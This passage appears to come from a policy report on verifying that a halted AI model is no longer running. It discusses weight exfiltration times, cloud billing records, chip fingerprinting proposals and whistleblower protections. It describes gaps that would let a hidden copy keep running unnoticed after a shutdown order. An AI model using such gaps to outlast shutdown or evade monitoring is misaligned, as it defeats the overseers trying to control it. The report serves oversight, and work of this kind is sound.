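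The server could also be outside the cluster. The uncompressed weights of Meta's model take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes per number, and a connection of ten gigabits a second could send them anywhere in the world in about 11 minutes. Developers can make this harder. Anthropic, for example, announced in 2025 that it limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. Such a limit would not help if the copy had left before the limit began.

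Confirming that no copy of the model is running is harder than confirming that training has stopped, which requires watching only a few large sites. An authority cannot rule out every suitable server in the world, so it can realistically establish only that every known copy has stopped and that there is no sign of another. To do that, it would need a complete list of copies, including those with cloud providers and government customers, and a record of everyone who had access to the weights.

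Cloud providers can confirm part of that list. They record which customer used which chips and when, for billing. But those records usually do not identify the model, and the provider may have promised not to look at its customers' work. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies report when a foreign customer trains a large model with potentially dangerous uses. A similar reporting requirement could apply during an emergency, though a small job running one stolen copy might still look like ordinary customer activity.

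Chips could report more. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software to help customers check where their chips are, but location alone would not show what a chip was doing. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a more ambitious system, in which each chip would occasionally store a fingerprint of the weights it was training. The developer would keep a full record of its training. An inspector would rerun short parts of that training and compare the results with the fingerprints on a sample of chips, because a secret run would leave fingerprints that matched nothing in the record.

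That system is still a proposal. It would do little about chips already in use that lack the necessary features, and it is designed for large training runs, not for a single server producing answers.

### Protected whistleblowers

Employees may know about violations that no instrument can detect. Restarting a large training run takes engineers, and some of them would probably know about the order. California's SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, and forbids developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a serious danger. This protection covers only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who maintains servers might not qualify.

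Whistleblowers are also an unreliable source of evidence. A developer could keep a single copy of a model running with very few people knowing, and a worried employee may be mistaken about what the company is doing. Employees who own valuable shares have a financial reason to keep quiet. A whistleblower's report would therefore be better grounds for an immediate inspection than for a penalty. A handover commitment could protect all staff and contractors who make such reports. It should also protect the cloud provider's technicians, who may be the first to notice a server running when it should be off.
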